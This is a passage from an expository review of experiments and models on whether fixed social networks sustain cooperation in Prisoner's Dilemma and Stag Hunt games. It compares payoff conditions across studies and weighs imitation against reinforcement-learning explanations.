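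Switching rose with the payoff gap even among people who could not see it, probably because the gap depends on how many contacts cooperated. This link alone therefore does not show copying. Only the additional increase when earnings are visible suggests copying, and Grujić and Lenaerts acknowledge that this could be an emotional reaction to earning less. The statistics also treat each decision as a separate data point, although the decisions came from only nine groups whose members influenced one another. The effect is therefore less certain than the very small error probabilities suggest.

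An earlier experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel (2007) found no such effect. As Grujić and Lenaerts describe it, some participants saw every neighbour's payoff, while others saw only the average payoffs of cooperating and defecting neighbours. The two groups did not behave differently, and cooperation was lower than models predicted. But both groups could tell which choice had earned more, so they had enough information to copy it.

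### A fixed network that sustained cooperation

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, suspected that earlier experiments had used the wrong payoffs. They worked from the rule that cooperation spreads when b/c, the benefit divided by the cost per contact, exceeds the number of contacts k.

In their first experiment, 109 students at Yale played 50 rounds on small rings, with two contacts each and b/c = 6. Rescaled, this game has T = 1.2 and S = -0.2. Cooperation stayed high and stable when people kept their places on the ring, but declined when they changed places every round. In the second half of the rounds, cooperation was significantly higher on the fixed rings.

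The second experiment involved 1,163 people recruited online and tested every combination of b/c and k at values of 2, 4 and 6. Each session had about 24 people and lasted 15 rounds. Cooperation stabilised in the three combinations where b/c was above k and continued to decline in the other six. When b/c equalled k, final cooperation was no higher than when b/c was below k. The difference between combinations with b/c above k and the rest remained after adjusting statistically for b/c itself, so it did not come only from more generous payoffs. Cooperation again declined when contacts were reshuffled, even with b/c above k.

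Where b/c exceeded k, cooperators also clustered as the models require, with more cooperating contacts than defectors had. Defectors did not earn significantly more than cooperators in these cases, but they clearly did in the other combinations of b/c and k.

These results support the b/c rule's prediction, but do not show that people copied better-paid contacts. Rand and colleagues point out another explanation. A cooperator with one cooperating contact earns b - kc, which is positive exactly when b/c is greater than k. In that case, someone willing to cooperate as long as it does not lose money would need only one cooperating contact, and could decide without looking at anyone else's earnings.

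### Whether the experiments conflict

The payoffs can be compared by converting each game to an equivalent b/c. With R = 1 and P = 0, the formula is

equivalent b/c = (1 + T - S) / (T - S - 1).

| Experiment | Contacts | T | S | Equivalent b/c | Cooperation with fixed contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 4 | 1.5 | -0.5 | 3 | declined |
| Grujić and colleagues, Madrid | 8 | 1.43 | 0 | 5.67 | fell to about 20% |
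| Kirchkamp and Nagel | 4 or 10 | 1.25 | -0.25 | 5 | lower than predicted |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | 4, or 2 to 16 | 1.43 | 0 | 5.67 | fell to about 30% |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 4 | 1.25 | -0.25 | 5 | fell to about 30% |
| Rand and colleagues, Yale | 2 | 1.2 | -0.2 | 6 | stable and high |

The first two experiments do not conflict with the Yale result, because b/c was below the number of contacts in both. Nor does a 2007 experiment by Cassar, in which b/c and the number of contacts were both 4. Cassar's participants also could not see their neighbours' payoffs.

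The other three failures meet the condition, at least in the networks with few contacts, so they need a different explanation. Rand and colleagues argue that Kirchkamp and Nagel's participants had to experiment because nobody had told them the payoffs. They also note that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once, with high-school students who may have experimented more. Neither objection applies to Grujić and Lenaerts, who explained the payoffs and ran nine groups of mostly university students.

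Experimenting breaks up clusters of cooperators. In the online experiment, a cooperator whose contacts all cooperated still switched to defection 5.1% of the time when b/c exceeded k, and 14.1% of the time otherwise. An agent that only copies its contacts could not make this switch. With a switching rate of 5.1%, Rand and colleagues calculate that b/c must exceed 3.35 for two contacts and 4.99 for four. Grujić and Lenaerts used b/c = 5 with four contacts, just above this limit, so a little more experimenting would be enough to account for the decline they found.

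By the same calculation, the running example with S = -0.4 and T = 1.2 should not sustain cooperation among people with four contacts. Its equivalent b/c is 4.33, which is above 4 but below 4.99.

The experiments therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Fixed contacts helped cooperation when people had few contacts and the benefit of cooperating was large relative to its cost. Cooperation was not stable when the condition failed or was only narrowly met. The large experiment by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues is the hardest to reconcile with the rule, since its b/c of 5.67 is clearly above 4.99. Either a higher rate of experimenting or a real failure of the rule could explain this result. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review, adds that the number and positions of the first cooperators may also matter.

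### Models in which neighbours' earnings play no part

Moody conditional cooperation can make the network almost irrelevant. As an illustration, suppose that people who have just cooperated do so again with probability 0.4 + 0.4x, where x is the share of their contacts who cooperated. People who have just defected cooperate with probability 0.2. If everyone's contacts are typical of the population, the share of cooperators c settles where

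c = c(0.4 + 0.4c) + 0.2(1 - c),

which gives about 29%. The number of contacts does not enter the equation. The network makes a difference only if cooperators have more cooperative contacts than defectors do, and even a gap of 10 percentage points raises cooperation only to about 31%. Neither full cooperation nor full defection is an absorbing state here, because people sometimes change their choice even when all their contacts agree with them.

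*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) reached the same conclusion with a model based on the observed mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators. The model predicted the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in a population where everyone meets everyone. The results of Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' experiment later matched this prediction.

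Cimini and Sanchez (2015), in *How Evolutionary Dynamics Affects Network Reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested whether other rules that ignore neighbours' payoffs have the same effect. Each simulated agent adjusted its own probability of cooperating over time. The networks included lattices, random networks, scale-free networks, and two measured from email and from a system for exchanging encrypted messages. The table gives the results for T = 1.5.

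| Rule | Does it use neighbours' payoffs? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate-the-best, proportional imitation and similar rules | yes | depends on the network |
| Copy a random contact | no | average cooperation stays near its starting level on every network |
| Best response | no | full defection on every network at S = -0.5, slow decline at S = 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | no | 30% to 40% cooperation on every network |

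Under reinforcement learning, agents repeat choices that gave them a satisfactory payoff and avoid those that did not. The 30% to 40% figure, which is close to the level in several experiments, applies when the threshold for a satisfactory payoff is halfway between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* also finds that rules based on an agent's own satisfaction give the same predictions on a large class of networks, and suggests this may be because the rules ignore neighbours' payoffs.

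But a network can still affect cooperation when players ignore their neighbours' payoffs. In *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, simulated agents learned only from their own payoffs. With two contacts each, they cooperated more on a fixed network than on a reshuffled one when b/c was 6, but the difference disappeared when b/c was 2. This matches both the Yale result and the earlier failures. Cimini and Sanchez would probably have missed the effect, because their artificial networks averaged ten contacts per agent and their main example with a negative S is equivalent to b/c = 3.

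People may still copy to some extent. Cimini and Sanchez note that the experiments have not fully ruled out imitate-the-best, if people depart from it in about 30% of their choices. Vilone and colleagues suggest that a mixture of imitate-the-best and blind copying could produce moody conditional cooperation. But their model cannot explain why people surrounded by cooperators sometimes defect, because both rules are forms of copying.

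In recent simulations, language-model agents with assigned personality types also played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas on networks. Small-world networks, in which a few long-distance links shorten the paths between agents, reduced cooperation. Placing cooperative personalities at the hubs of scale-free networks increased it. These results do not establish that the agents copied better-paid contacts, or that people would behave in the same way.

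### Coordination experiments

In a Stag Hunt, the network may affect which equilibrium people reach. Economists have studied coordination games on circles, random networks and small-world networks, for example in Cassar's 2007 experiments. In *Social Network Effects on Coordination*, Zhang and Bolton (2012) instead varied how many contacts people had.

The experiment involved 160 people, mainly students at Penn State, in groups of eight. Each person had two or three contacts, and these changed in each of the 20 rounds. A cooperator lost a fixed 100 points in some groups and 130 in others, and gained 80 points for each contact who also cooperated. Defecting always earned zero, so this is the simplest kind of Stag Hunt. Full cooperation and full defection were both equilibria in every group.

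A small difference in the number of contacts had a large effect:

| Share of people with three contacts | Average number of contacts | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 2.5 | above 90% in every round, above 95% after the third |
| One quarter | 2.25 | roughly 50% to 70% |

The fixed cost helps to explain this result. At a cost of 100, a person with two contacts gains on average from cooperating only if each contact is more than 62.5% likely to cooperate. With three contacts, the threshold is 41.7%. At a cost of 130, the thresholds are 81% and 54%. People with three contacts therefore have more reason to cooperate, which also gives everyone else more reason to expect cooperation.

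Behaviour in the groups with fewer contacts fits this explanation. The odds of cooperating were 8.6 times as high for people with three contacts as for people with two at the lower cost, and 4.7 times as high at the higher cost. The higher cost did not significantly reduce overall cooperation, but with only five groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

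The advantage of having more contacts depends on this way of charging for cooperation. In the Stag Hunts of the earlier sections, each defecting contact lowers a cooperator's payoff by the same amount, so extra contacts do not reduce the share of cooperators an agent needs for cooperation to be worthwhile. Zhang and Bolton's experiment shows that the number of contacts can determine which equilibrium people reach, even when nobody keeps the same neighbours. Because contacts changed every round, the experiment could not test whether lasting clusters or copying a successful neighbour help people reach the better equilibrium.
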